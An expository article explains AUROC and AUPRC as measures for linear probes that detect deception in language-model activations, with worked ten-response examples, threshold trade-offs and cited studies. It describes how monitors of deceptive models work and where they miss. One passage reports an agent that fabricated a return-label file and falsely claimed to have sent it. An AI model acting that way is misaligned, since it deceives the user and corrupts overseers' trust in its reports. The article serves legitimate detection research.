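# AUROC and AUPRC as measures of deception probes in language models

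## What a deception probe outputs and how its errors are counted

A deception probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score, which is higher when the model's response is more likely to be deceptive. Researchers build these probes because a model's text can mislead without showing any sign of it, and because the model already computes the activations as it writes. AUROC and AUPRC each summarize how well a probe's scores separate deceptive responses from honest ones. Both are calculated from counts of the deceptive responses the probe flags and the honest responses it flags by mistake. Those counts depend on how the probe turns a whole response into one score and on how the test set defines "deceptive".

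### Activations and the probe's direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called its activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation as the sum of the token's input embedding, which is the vector the model starts from, and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Attention moves information between tokens, so a late token's activation can reflect everything earlier in the conversation.

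A linear probe is a direction *w* in the model's activation space. Its score for an activation *h* is the dot product *w*·*h*, which is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

Finding a useful *w* requires labelled activations. A common way to get them is the instruction pair, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rebuild it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They start from 306 true facts and write two conversations for each. A system prompt, the instruction that precedes the user's message, describes the assistant as honest in one conversation and as deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact, and the response in both conversations is the same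 true sentence with its last five words removed, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Since the response text is identical, any difference in its activations must come from the system prompt. The probe gets only the response tokens, because it could read the label directly from the system prompt.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that a complete sentence would let the probe learn whether the stated fact is true. With the ending removed, the probe has to learn from whatever the system prompt changed inside the model. The paper's own version drops the last five tokens.

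Logistic regression then fits the direction. In the form that Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write down, the probability of deception is

P(deceptive | *h*) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *b* is a constant offset. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until deceptive examples get probabilities near 1 and honest examples get probabilities near 0. An alternative that takes less compute skips this training and sets *w* to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest activation.

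Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of short prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of response tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in detection performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. A published result for a deception probe therefore depends largely on the wording of the prompt pair used to train it.

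### One score per response

The probe gives a score to every token, but a monitor has to decide about a response. Something has to combine the token scores, and the three simplest rules are the mean, the maximum and the last token. They can disagree completely. Here are three invented responses of three tokens each:

| Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
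| 3, −1, −1 | 0.33 | **3** | −1 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | **2** |

Each rule puts a different response at the top (in bold), although the probe and its token scores never changed.

Bajwa and Poesio score each token and average the scores. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, average the activations over the response, then take a single dot product. The two methods give the same result for a linear score, but they would give different results if σ were applied to each token's score before averaging.

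The maximum token score suits long outputs in which the deceptive claim may fill only one sentence. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that act over many turns, and scores each run by the highest token score anywhere in the agent's text. However, a single token with a mistakenly high score can rank an honest run above a deceptive one, and a longer run has more tokens that might be scored wrongly.

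Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, uses only the last token of the response, reasoning that the model has fully committed to its answer by then. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, often make the final token more informative by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and writing the model's reply for it. They then take the difference between the probe's scores after "Yes." and after "No."

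No single rule for combining token scores is best in every setting. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently badly and the mean did well. They were looking for conversations in which a lot is at stake, where the evidence tends to be spread over the whole text. But Sadeghi and Becker, who tested the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews, found that the last token beat the maximum in all three models they tried. Neither comparison concerned deception. Bajwa and Poesio, who did include deception, report that the best rule depends on the behaviour and the data. It makes sense to treat the rule as part of the detector, because changing it changes how the same responses are ranked.

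### What "deceptive" means in a test set

Counting a probe's errors requires labeling every response as deceptive (positive) or honest (negative). Most test sets define the positives by what the model believes, and some by what the model did.

*The MASK Benchmark*, by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), gives the clearest version of the belief-based definition. A model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the facts. A model that believes a wrong figure for the 2020 US poverty rate and reports that figure is therefore inaccurate but honest. If a model gives the correct 11.4% when asked neutrally but a different number when a prompt pushes it to, the second answer is a lie.

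"Belief" is defined here by how a model answers questions. Ren and colleagues ask about the same proposition three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers are inconsistent, they treat the model as having no belief, so its statement cannot count as a lie. Al Zami and colleagues likewise define belief as what a model consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. This distinguishes lies from hallucinations, which are false statements made without a contrary belief.

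Hollinsworth and colleagues use the term "knowing falsehood" and accept three kinds of evidence for what the model believes. The conversation may already contain the fact, for instance in the output of a software tool. The model may state the fact once the researchers remove the incentive to deny it. The model's training may also have required it to learn the fact. They accept that a knowing falsehood can therefore be true, because a model with a mistaken belief can try to say something false and say something true by accident.

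Zhang and colleagues label deception almost entirely without reference to what the model believes. Their agents carry out everyday errands in simulated apps, and an auditor (another language model, voting three times) compares each agent's report with the record of what it did and observed. The auditor looks for claims that the record contradicts, omissions of material facts the agent had already seen, and evasive wording about a problem it knew of. In one errand, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent was deceptive and received the higher task-completion score.

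Honest errors are negatives under both definitions, whether the model sincerely gives a wrong answer or an agent fails a task and reports the failure. A probe that fires on falsehood or failure in general will therefore produce false positives, even if it scores well on a test set where every false statement is a lie.

The labels are less reliable than the arithmetic that follows. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that plays a deceptive character may only be following instructions in a fiction. A prompt meant to pressure a model into lying may instead change what the model believes, making the supposed lie an honest statement.

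In one of Kumar's datasets, a system prompt told the model to lie, but the model answered correctly anyway in 29–41% of the examples labelled "deceptive". Kumar's probe flagged these correct answers as reliably as it flagged the real lies. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the model's state under a deceptive prompt, which might be an intent to deceive or only recognition of the prompt. In either case, a "true positive" is a response that both the probe and the label mark as deceptive, so it is only as reliable as the label.

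### Ten responses and a threshold

Take a test set of ten responses, three deceptive (D) and seven honest (H). A probe scores all ten. Sorted from the highest score to the lowest, they come out as

**D H D H H D H H H H**

The probe ranks the responses fairly well. The highest-scoring response is deceptive and the four lowest are honest, but one honest response outscores two deceptive ones, and one deceptive response ranks sixth.

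To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a response. Put it between the third response and the fourth. The monitor flags D H D and lets the other seven pass, and every response falls into one cell of a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 2 true positives | 1 false positive |
| **Not flagged** | 1 false negative | 6 true negatives |

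Four ratios come straight out of it.

- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of deceptive responses that the monitor flags: 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3.
- The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that it flags: 1 / (1 + 6) = 1/7, or about 14%.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are deceptive: 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3.
- Prevalence is the share of all responses that are deceptive: 3/10.

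Precision equals recall here only because the monitor flags three responses and the test set happens to contain three deceptive ones. Recall divides by the number of deceptive responses and the false-positive rate by the number of honest ones, so each uses only one column of the table. Precision divides by the number of flagged responses, so it uses both columns. Prevalence describes the test set and does not depend on the probe.

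None of these ratios is enough on its own. A probe can get perfect recall, for example, by flagging every response. Moustafa and colleagues report a probe with a recall of 1.00 on a set of lies that models told about themselves, but on the same responses, a random lie scored higher than a random honest answer only 54% of the time. Since practically all the lies scored above the threshold, every honest answer below it scored lower than practically all the lies. At most about 54% of the honest answers can therefore have been below the threshold, so the probe must have flagged at least about 46% of them.

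### The trouble with accuracy

Accuracy, the share of all responses that the monitor classifies correctly, combines both kinds of error into one number. In the example it is (2 + 6) / 10 = 80%. A monitor that never flags a response would score 70%, only 10 points lower, because it would classify all seven honest responses correctly while catching no deception.

It gets worse when deception is rare. Accuracy is a weighted average,

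accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-positive rate),

and the weights come from the data. Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive, a prevalence of 0.1%. The detector that never fires is now 99.9% accurate, and it still catches nothing. The probe from the example, if it kept its recall of 2/3 and its false-positive rate of 1/7, would be 85.7% accurate. Anyone choosing by accuracy would throw away the probe that catches two thirds of the deception and keep the one that catches none.

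Balanced accuracy, which Al Zami and colleagues use for some of their results, corrects this by averaging recall and (1 − false-positive rate), which gives the two groups equal weight. The silent detector drops to 50%, and the example probe gets 76% at any prevalence. But like every ratio so far, balanced accuracy holds for only one threshold. In the example, moving the threshold up to just below the first response lowers recall to 1/3 with no false positives, while moving it down to just below the sixth raises recall to 1 with a false-positive rate of 3/7.

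### When nobody knows the threshold

There is no natural threshold for a deception probe. Moustafa and colleagues use a probability of 0.5 by default, but Bajwa and Poesio point out that no threshold is comparable across probes. Scores from logistic regression centre on zero and raw scores from a difference of means do not, so a threshold that is sensible for one is arbitrary for the other. A threshold chosen on the training data also does not carry over reliably to new data.

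The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag, so the same probe could need very different thresholds in different roles. McKenzie and colleagues consider a monitor whose false positives directly affect users and so must be very rare, and another that only passes suspicious cases to a slower and more expensive monitor. For the second, they suggest that flagging 20–40% of the harmless cases could be acceptable.

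Someone comparing two probes in a paper usually doesn't know what role the probes will have, or whether anyone will deploy them. But they do have each probe's ranking of the examples by score, and every possible threshold divides that ranking in two. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds by plotting recall against the false-positive rate and taking the area under the curve. AUPRC does the same with precision against recall.

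## The ROC curve and AUROC

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. The name comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, count nearly 8,000 papers that used ROC curves in 2017, compared with fewer than 50 a year up to 1990.

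### Drawing the curve

Take the ten responses again, ranked D H D H H D H H H H. Put the threshold above all of them, so that the monitor flags nothing, then lower it past one response at a time. Each step adds one response to the flagged group:

| Responses flagged | Latest one | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | D | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | H | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| 3 | D | 1/7 | 2/3 |
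| 4 | H | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| 5 | H | 3/7 | 2/3 |
| 6 | D | 3/7 | 1 |
| 7 to 10 | H, H, H, H | 4/7, 5/7, 6/7, 1 | 1 |

The curve joins these points, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis* (Flach, 2007) recommends drawing it directly from the ranking, without the table. The curve starts in the bottom left corner. Going down the ranking, it moves up by one divided by the number of positives for each positive, and right by one divided by the number of negatives for each negative. Here, it moves up by 1/3 for each D and right by 1/7 for each H, forming a staircase that ends in the top right corner.

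A perfect probe would rank all three deceptive responses first. Its staircase would rise along the left edge to the top before moving right, and the area under it would be 1.

The area under the staircase consists of seven columns, one for each honest response, each 1/7 wide. Each column's height is the recall when the threshold passes that response. From left to right, the heights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 17/3. Multiplying by 1/7 gives an AUROC of 17/21, or about 0.81. Because the columns are equally wide, AUROC is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1.

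### Counting pairs

The same AUROC can be calculated without the curve. Pairing every deceptive response with every honest one gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of them in which the deceptive response has the higher score. The top-ranked deceptive response outscores all 7 honest ones, the next outscores 6, and the last outscores 4, so the AUROC is 17/21.

The area under the curve equals the share of pairs that the probe orders correctly. To see why, we can divide the square that contains the curve into 21 equal rectangles, with a column for each honest response and a row for each deceptive one, so that each rectangle represents one pair. A rectangle lies under the curve exactly when the curve steps up for the deceptive response before it steps right for the honest one, which happens when the deceptive response scored higher.

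Recent papers on probes usually define AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen example of the target behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Bajwa and Poesio use this definition, as do Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, which studies probes that detect a language model's mistakes in calling software tools.

Suppose an observer is given one signal and one noise sample and has to say which is which. The area under the ROC curve is the share of such choices that the observer gets right. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this result in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* for radiologists, who were comparing imaging systems by their ROC curves without a clear account of what the area meant. Hanley and McNeil credit the result to Green and Swets's 1966 book on signal detection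 theory. The proof doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores.

Hanley and McNeil also show that the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney test, a standard statistical test of whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another, is based on the share of correctly ordered pairs. The Mann-Whitney count for the ten responses is 17, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives AUROC.

A tied pair counts as half. Suppose the third and fourth responses in the example, a D and an H, had the same score. No threshold could separate them, so the curve would move diagonally past both at once and cut one rectangle in half. AUROC would drop to 16.5/21, or 0.79.

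Probe scores rarely tie because they have many decimal places, but ties matter a lot for a detector that gives coarse ratings, such as a language model grading responses from 1 to 10. In Hanley and McNeil's worked example, one reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, 310 were tied. Giving ties half credit produces an area of 0.893, compared with 0.84 for no credit and 0.95 for full credit.

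### Scores at and below 0.5

A ranking in random order puts the deceptive response first in half the pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5 on average. (A small test set can land well away from 0.5 by luck.) The reverse doesn't hold, because an AUROC of 0.5 can come from a ranking that is far from random. Consider

**D D H H H H D D**

Suppose a probe scores four deceptive and four honest responses. Two of the deceptive responses score higher than every honest one, and the other two score lower than every honest one. The probe therefore ranks 8 of the 16 deceptive-honest pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Yet a monitor that flagged only the top two responses would catch half of the deceptive ones with no false positives. A probe could produce this pattern if it responded strongly to one kind of lie and in the opposite direction to another.

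An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest responses tend to outscore deceptive ones. Reversing the sign of every score makes each correctly ordered pair incorrect and vice versa, so an AUROC of *A* becomes 1 − *A*. Reversing the example ranking gives an AUROC of 4/21, or 0.19.

Researchers therefore have to decide whether higher or lower scores indicate deception before computing the AUROC. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which tries to detect deception from measures of a model's confidence, orients all its scores so that higher values are stronger evidence of deception. For example, it uses 1 − *b*, where *b* is the model's belief in its own statement. On responses to MASK from a Qwen model, 1 − *b* had an AUROC of 0.864 against a monitor's labels. Using *b* itself would have given an AUROC of 0.136, but *b* is just as informative if lower values are read as evidence of deception.

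If a trained probe has an AUROC of 0.2 on a new test set, the direction it learned in training is informative there but points the wrong way. Flipping the sign of its scores gives an AUROC of 0.8, but a researcher who does this after seeing the result has used the test labels to choose the detector. A deployed monitor doesn't have labels that could be used to decide when to flip the sign.

### Thresholds and calibration

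The count of pairs depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, adding a constant or applying any other strictly increasing function doesn't change AUROC. The raw dot product *w*·*h* and the logistic probability σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) therefore give the same AUROC when each response has a single activation *h*. A researcher can also compare a logistic-regression probe with a difference-of-means probe without putting their scores on a common scale. This holds only when the function is applied to the final score of each response rather than to the separate token scores.

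Rounding creates an exception in practice. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds both σ(40) and σ(50) to exactly 1, so the distinct raw scores 40 and 50 become tied. Computing AUROC from the raw scores avoids this.

AUROC doesn't provide a threshold or show whether one chosen on the training data will still work elsewhere. It also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a probe's probabilities match actual frequencies. If a calibrated probe gives each response in a group an 80% probability of being deceptive, about 80% of them are. A probe that gives every honest response a probability of 0.97 and every deceptive one 0.99 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it flags every response as deceptive.

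Gneiting and Vogel prove that the ROC curve, the overall distribution of scores and the prevalence together determine the full relationship between scores and labels. The curve alone does not determine this relationship, and AUROC contains even less information because it reduces the curve to a single number.

Moustafa and colleagues chose AUROC because they wanted to know how well a linear direction separates truthful from deceptive internal states, and they leave false-positive trade-offs at strict thresholds to future work. AUROC is a reasonable choice for a study of representations, but their scores are no evidence that the same probes could serve as monitors.

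### Prevalence

Suppose we add 99 copies of each honest response to the example, with the same scores. There are now 3 deceptive responses and 700 honest ones, and prevalence has fallen from 30% to about 0.4%. The deceptive responses outscore 700, 600 and 400 honest ones, which is 1,700 of the 2,100 pairs, so the AUROC is still 17/21.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one of the two groups, so neither rate depends on the groups' sizes as long as the score distribution within each group stays the same. Yeats and colleagues rely on this property when they call AUROC "invariant to class imbalance" and therefore reliable for comparing models that make errors at different rates.

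Webb and Ting (2005) argue in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance Under Varying Class Distributions* that the condition often fails. When one class becomes rarer in the real world, whatever made it rarer may also change what the members of each class look like.

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, reply that whether the ROC curve stays the same when class proportions change depends on the direction of causation. In Webb and Ting's example, whether someone plays golf depends on the weather and on prior commitments. If people start playing more often, the weather or their commitments have probably changed, and so have the inputs to the classifier. Fawcett and Flach's contrasting example is an infection that causes fever and coughing. An epidemic makes infected people more common, but each infected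 person has the same symptoms as before, so the ROC curve doesn't change. They concede that it can still change if a class contains subgroups that grow at different rates. In mobile phone fraud, for instance, the legitimate customers include business users and teenagers, who behave differently.

A model usually lies because something in its prompt gives it a reason to, and the prompt also affects the activations that the probe reads. If deception becomes rarer because fewer prompts put the model under pressure, the honest responses change too, with a smaller share given under pressure and more coming from ordinary conversation.

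AUROC against a mixture of honest responses is the average of the AUROCs against each kind, weighted by its share, because each pair compared contains one deceptive response and one honest response. For example, a probe that scores 0.98 against ordinary conversation and 0.70 against honest answers under pressure has an AUROC of 0.84 when the two kinds have equal shares. Adding ordinary conversation until it makes up 95% of the honest responses lowers the prevalence of deception and raises the AUROC to about 0.97, even though the probe and the lies are the same.

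The same caution applies to Yeats and colleagues' comparison of models. They sort incorrect tool calls into six types, from unparseable output to a plausible but wrong value. Two models with different error rates may also make different kinds of errors, and AUROC corrects only for the difference in rates.

### Where the errors lie

In the example ranking, an honest response sits directly above a deceptive one at positions 2 and 3 and at positions 5 and 6. Swapping the upper pair gives D D H H H D H H H H, and swapping the lower pair gives D H D H D H H H H H. Each swap alone corrects the order of one pair, raising AUROC to 18/21, or 0.86.

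Which of the two improved rankings is more useful depends on what the monitor has to do. If it must avoid all false positives, it can catch two of the three deceptive responses with the first ranking but only one with the second. If it must catch all three, it also flags three honest responses with the first ranking and two with the second. The rankings' ROC curves cross, which Hanley and McNeil noted is possible for two curves with the same area.

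McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that correcting a mistake between two neighbours in the ranking always raises AUROC by the same amount, wherever the mistake is. They also rewrite AUROC as 1 minus the average false-positive rate over thresholds set at the deceptive responses' scores, with each deceptive response weighted equally. In the example, those rates are 0, 1/7 and 3/7, and their average is 4/21.

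McDermott and colleagues consider equal weighting appropriate for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used, because there is no reason to prefer one correction to another. That argument is sound, but people who build deception probes often know something about how they will be used. A monitor that reads a large volume of mostly honest responses can flag only a small fraction of them. If that fraction is 1%, the relevant part of the ROC curve is the leftmost 1% of its width, which can contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC. The rest of the area comes from thresholds that this monitor would never use. For a first filter that needs little compute and can tolerate many false positives, much more of the curve matters and AUROC is a better guide.

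### Two normal distributions with equal spread

Estimating recall at a low false-positive rate from AUROC requires an assumption about the shape of the score distributions. The simplest is that honest and deceptive scores are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that the deceptive mean is *d* standard deviations higher.

Measure scores in standard deviations from the honest mean. Now draw one deceptive and one honest score at random and subtract the honest one. The difference is also normal. Its mean is *d*, and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

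AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2), or equivalently *d* = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses the formula in reverse to simulate scores with a chosen AUROC.

To get a false-positive rate of *f*, put the threshold at *t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *f*). Recall is then the share of deceptive scores above it, Φ(*d* − *t*). For an AUROC of 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so *d* is about 3.29. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.326, and recall is Φ(0.96), or about 83%. A rate of 0.1% puts it at 3.090, and recall falls to Φ(0.20), or about 58%. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

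| AUROC | *d* | Recall at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 46% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 98% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Gneiting and Vogel propose calling an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99 "very strong". In this model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. If a monitor is allowed one false positive per thousand honest responses, a small increase in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the share of deceptive responses it misses from 42% to 10%.

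These figures depend heavily on the assumption that honest and deceptive scores are equally spread out. Gneiting and Vogel also give the curve for normal distributions with different spreads. If AUROC stays at 0.99 but the deceptive scores are twice as spread out as the honest ones, recall is 92% at a 1% false-positive rate and 85% at 0.1%. If the honest scores are twice as spread out instead, recall at those rates is 71% and 16%. In the second case, a few honest responses score so high that the very highest scores are more typical of honesty than of deception.

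Without an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve, AUROC puts almost no constraint on its left end. Suppose 1% of the honest responses score above every deceptive one and the other 99% score below all of them. AUROC is then 0.99, but no threshold with a false-positive rate under 1% catches any deceptive responses. If instead 99% of the deceptive responses score above every honest one and the other 1% score below all of them, AUROC is still 0.99, but a threshold can catch 99% of the deceptive responses with no false positives.

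Real scores can be far from normally distributed. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) found that radiologists' confidence scores for bowel scans clustered around two separate values, so the area under a fitted curve depended mostly on regions with no patient data and changed with the fitting method. Counting pairs avoids that problem, but converting AUROC into recall requires assuming normality again. Two of Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high-stakes conversations had AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968 on the same test set. From these AUROCs, the equal-spread model predicts recalls of 57% and 62% at a 1% false-positive rate, but the measured recalls were 40% and 68%.

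## The precision-recall curve and AUPRC

A precision-recall curve plots a probe's precision against its recall as the threshold drops, and AUPRC is the area under that curve. Precision is the share of flagged responses that an investigator would find to be deceptive. It therefore depends on how many false positives there are relative to true positives, whereas the ROC curve measures false positives relative to all honest responses. Precision-recall curves are common in information retrieval, where nearly every document is irrelevant to a query and counting the irrelevant ones that a search engine left out is of little use.

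### Average precision

Take the ranking D H D H H D H H H H and lower the threshold past one response at a time:

| Responses flagged | Latest one | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | H | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | D | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | H | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 5 | H | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 6 | D | 1 | 3/6 |
| 7 to 10 | H, H, H, H | 1 | 3/7, 3/8, 3/9, 3/10 |

The curve is jagged because flagging another honest response lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, so the curve drops straight down. When the monitor flags another deceptive response, recall rises by 1/3 and precision goes back up. At the right end of the curve, the monitor flags every response, so precision equals the prevalence of deception, 3/10.

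The usual way to compute AUPRC is average precision, the mean of the precisions at the deceptive responses. Here it is (1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or 0.72. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives the general formula:

AP = Σ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) *P*ₙ

*P*ₙ and *R*ₙ are the precision and recall at the *n*th threshold, so each precision is weighted by the recall gained at that threshold. A threshold that adds only honest responses gains no recall and contributes nothing to the sum.

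AUPRC has no counterpart to the pair-counting interpretation of AUROC. Flach and Kull (2015) point out in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that AUPRC has only a geometric interpretation, as the expected precision at a recall level chosen uniformly at random.

AUPRC also has a different baseline from AUROC. A random ranking has a precision close to the prevalence at every recall, so its AUPRC is about 0.30 here, while its AUROC would be 0.5. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) shows that the prevalence only approximates the AUPRC baseline, and the gap is large in small collections. Over all 120 possible orderings of three deceptive and seven honest responses, the mean average precision is 0.45. It exceeds 0.30 because the precision at a deceptive response always counts that response itself as a true positive. The gap shrinks quickly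 in larger test sets. With 100 deceptive responses among 1,000, a random ranking averages 0.106, against a prevalence of 0.10.

### Ten copies of every honest response

Replacing each honest response with ten copies with the same score gives a test set of 3 deceptive responses and 70 honest ones, without changing the probe.

When the threshold is just below the second deceptive response, the monitor still catches two of the three, so recall stays at 2/3. It now flags 10 of the 70 honest responses instead of 1 of the 7, so the false-positive rate stays at 1/7. But precision falls from 2/3 to 2/12, because there are ten false positives instead of one and still only two true positives. When the threshold is just below the third deceptive response, precision falls from 3/6 to 3/33. Precision stays at 1 only when the threshold is just below the first, because no honest response scores higher than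 that one.

Average precision is therefore (1 + 2/12 + 3/33)/3, or about 0.42. The baseline has dropped to 3/73, or about 0.04, while AUROC is still 0.81.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes the dependence as a formula. If *r* is the ratio of deceptive to honest responses, then

precision = recall / (recall + false-positive rate / *r*).

Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the probe and its threshold, while *r* depends on the test set. Consider a probe that catches 50% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate, as the equal-spread normal model predicts for an AUROC of 0.95. Its precision is 98% when half the responses are deceptive, 85% when 10% are, 34% when 1% are, and 5% when 0.1% are.

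Williams tested the formula on simulated data with 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. When rescaled, the precision-recall curve from that balanced set closely matched the curve for a set with 500 positives, apart from noise due to the smaller sample.

The example also shows how much average precision can depend on a few responses at the top of the ranking. The first deceptive response contributes 1/3 however many copies of the honest responses we add, so average precision can't fall below 0.33. If even one honest response scored above that deceptive response, this minimum would no longer hold.

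### Joining the points

Average precision treats the curve as a series of steps. Some software instead joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the trapezoids under them. For the ten responses, the trapezoid method gives 0.68 rather than 0.72, because each line to a new deceptive response starts at a precision that the preceding honest responses have lowered.

Two points on an ROC curve can be joined by a straight line because a monitor can reach any point on that line by choosing randomly between the two thresholds for each response, with fixed probabilities. Davis and Goadrich (2006) explain in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that the same method doesn't produce a straight line between two points on a precision-recall curve. Choosing randomly mixes the counts of true and false positives in proportion to those probabilities, but precision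 is the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged responses, which also changes between the two points.

Their example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One threshold gives 5 true positives and 5 false positives, for a precision of 0.50 at a recall of 0.25. A lower threshold gives 10 true positives and 30 false positives, for a precision of 0.25 at a recall of 0.50. Between the two thresholds, each extra true positive adds five false positives. At a recall of 0.40, there are therefore 8 true positives and 20 false positives, for a precision of 0.286. A straight line between the two points would give 0.35.

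Linear interpolation can cause a large error when the points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the only known point between the ends of the curve has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.50, whereas correct interpolation gives 0.031.

The choice matters less for a linear probe, whose scores rarely tie, than for a detector with coarse ratings, which has only a few thresholds. Average precision avoids the straight line but penalizes ties. If the deceptive third response in the example tied with the honest fourth, the precision for the deceptive response would be 2/4, and average precision would drop from 0.72 to 0.67, the same as if the honest response had scored higher.

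Programs make these choices differently. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) evaluated ten popular tools, used in more than 3,000 published studies in total, and found that the tools ranked the same classifiers differently. Two probes' AUPRCs are therefore comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

### When two curves cross

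The ROC and precision-recall curves for one test set plot the same confusion matrices on different axes. Davis and Goadrich use this to prove that one curve dominates another (is at least as high everywhere) in ROC space exactly when it does so in precision-recall space.

The proof compares the two probes at equal recall, where they have caught the same number of deceptive responses. If the first probe's ROC curve is at least as high everywhere, it reaches that recall with no more false positives than the second, so its precision is at least as high. The converse also holds, because at equal recall, higher precision means fewer false positives and therefore a lower false-positive rate. So if one probe is at least as good as another at every level of recall, its AUROC and AUPRC are both at least as high.

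The theorem does not cover curves that cross, and most of the interesting comparisons involve such curves. Correcting one mistake in the example gives either D D H H H D H H H H or D H D H D H H H H H. Both rankings have an AUROC of 18/21, but the first raises average precision from 0.72 to 0.83, and the second raises it only to 0.76.

A formula from McDermott and colleagues explains the difference. Where AUROC averages the false-positive rates at the deceptive responses' scores, AUPRC first divides each of those rates by the share of all responses that the monitor flags at that threshold:

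AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false-positive rate / share flagged),

where π is the prevalence. Near the top of the ranking the share flagged is small, so dividing by it makes each false positive cost more. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting a mistake between neighbours always raises AUPRC more when the mistake is higher up.

The two areas can therefore rank probes in opposite orders. Davis and Goadrich construct a pair of crossing curves, again with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

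| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

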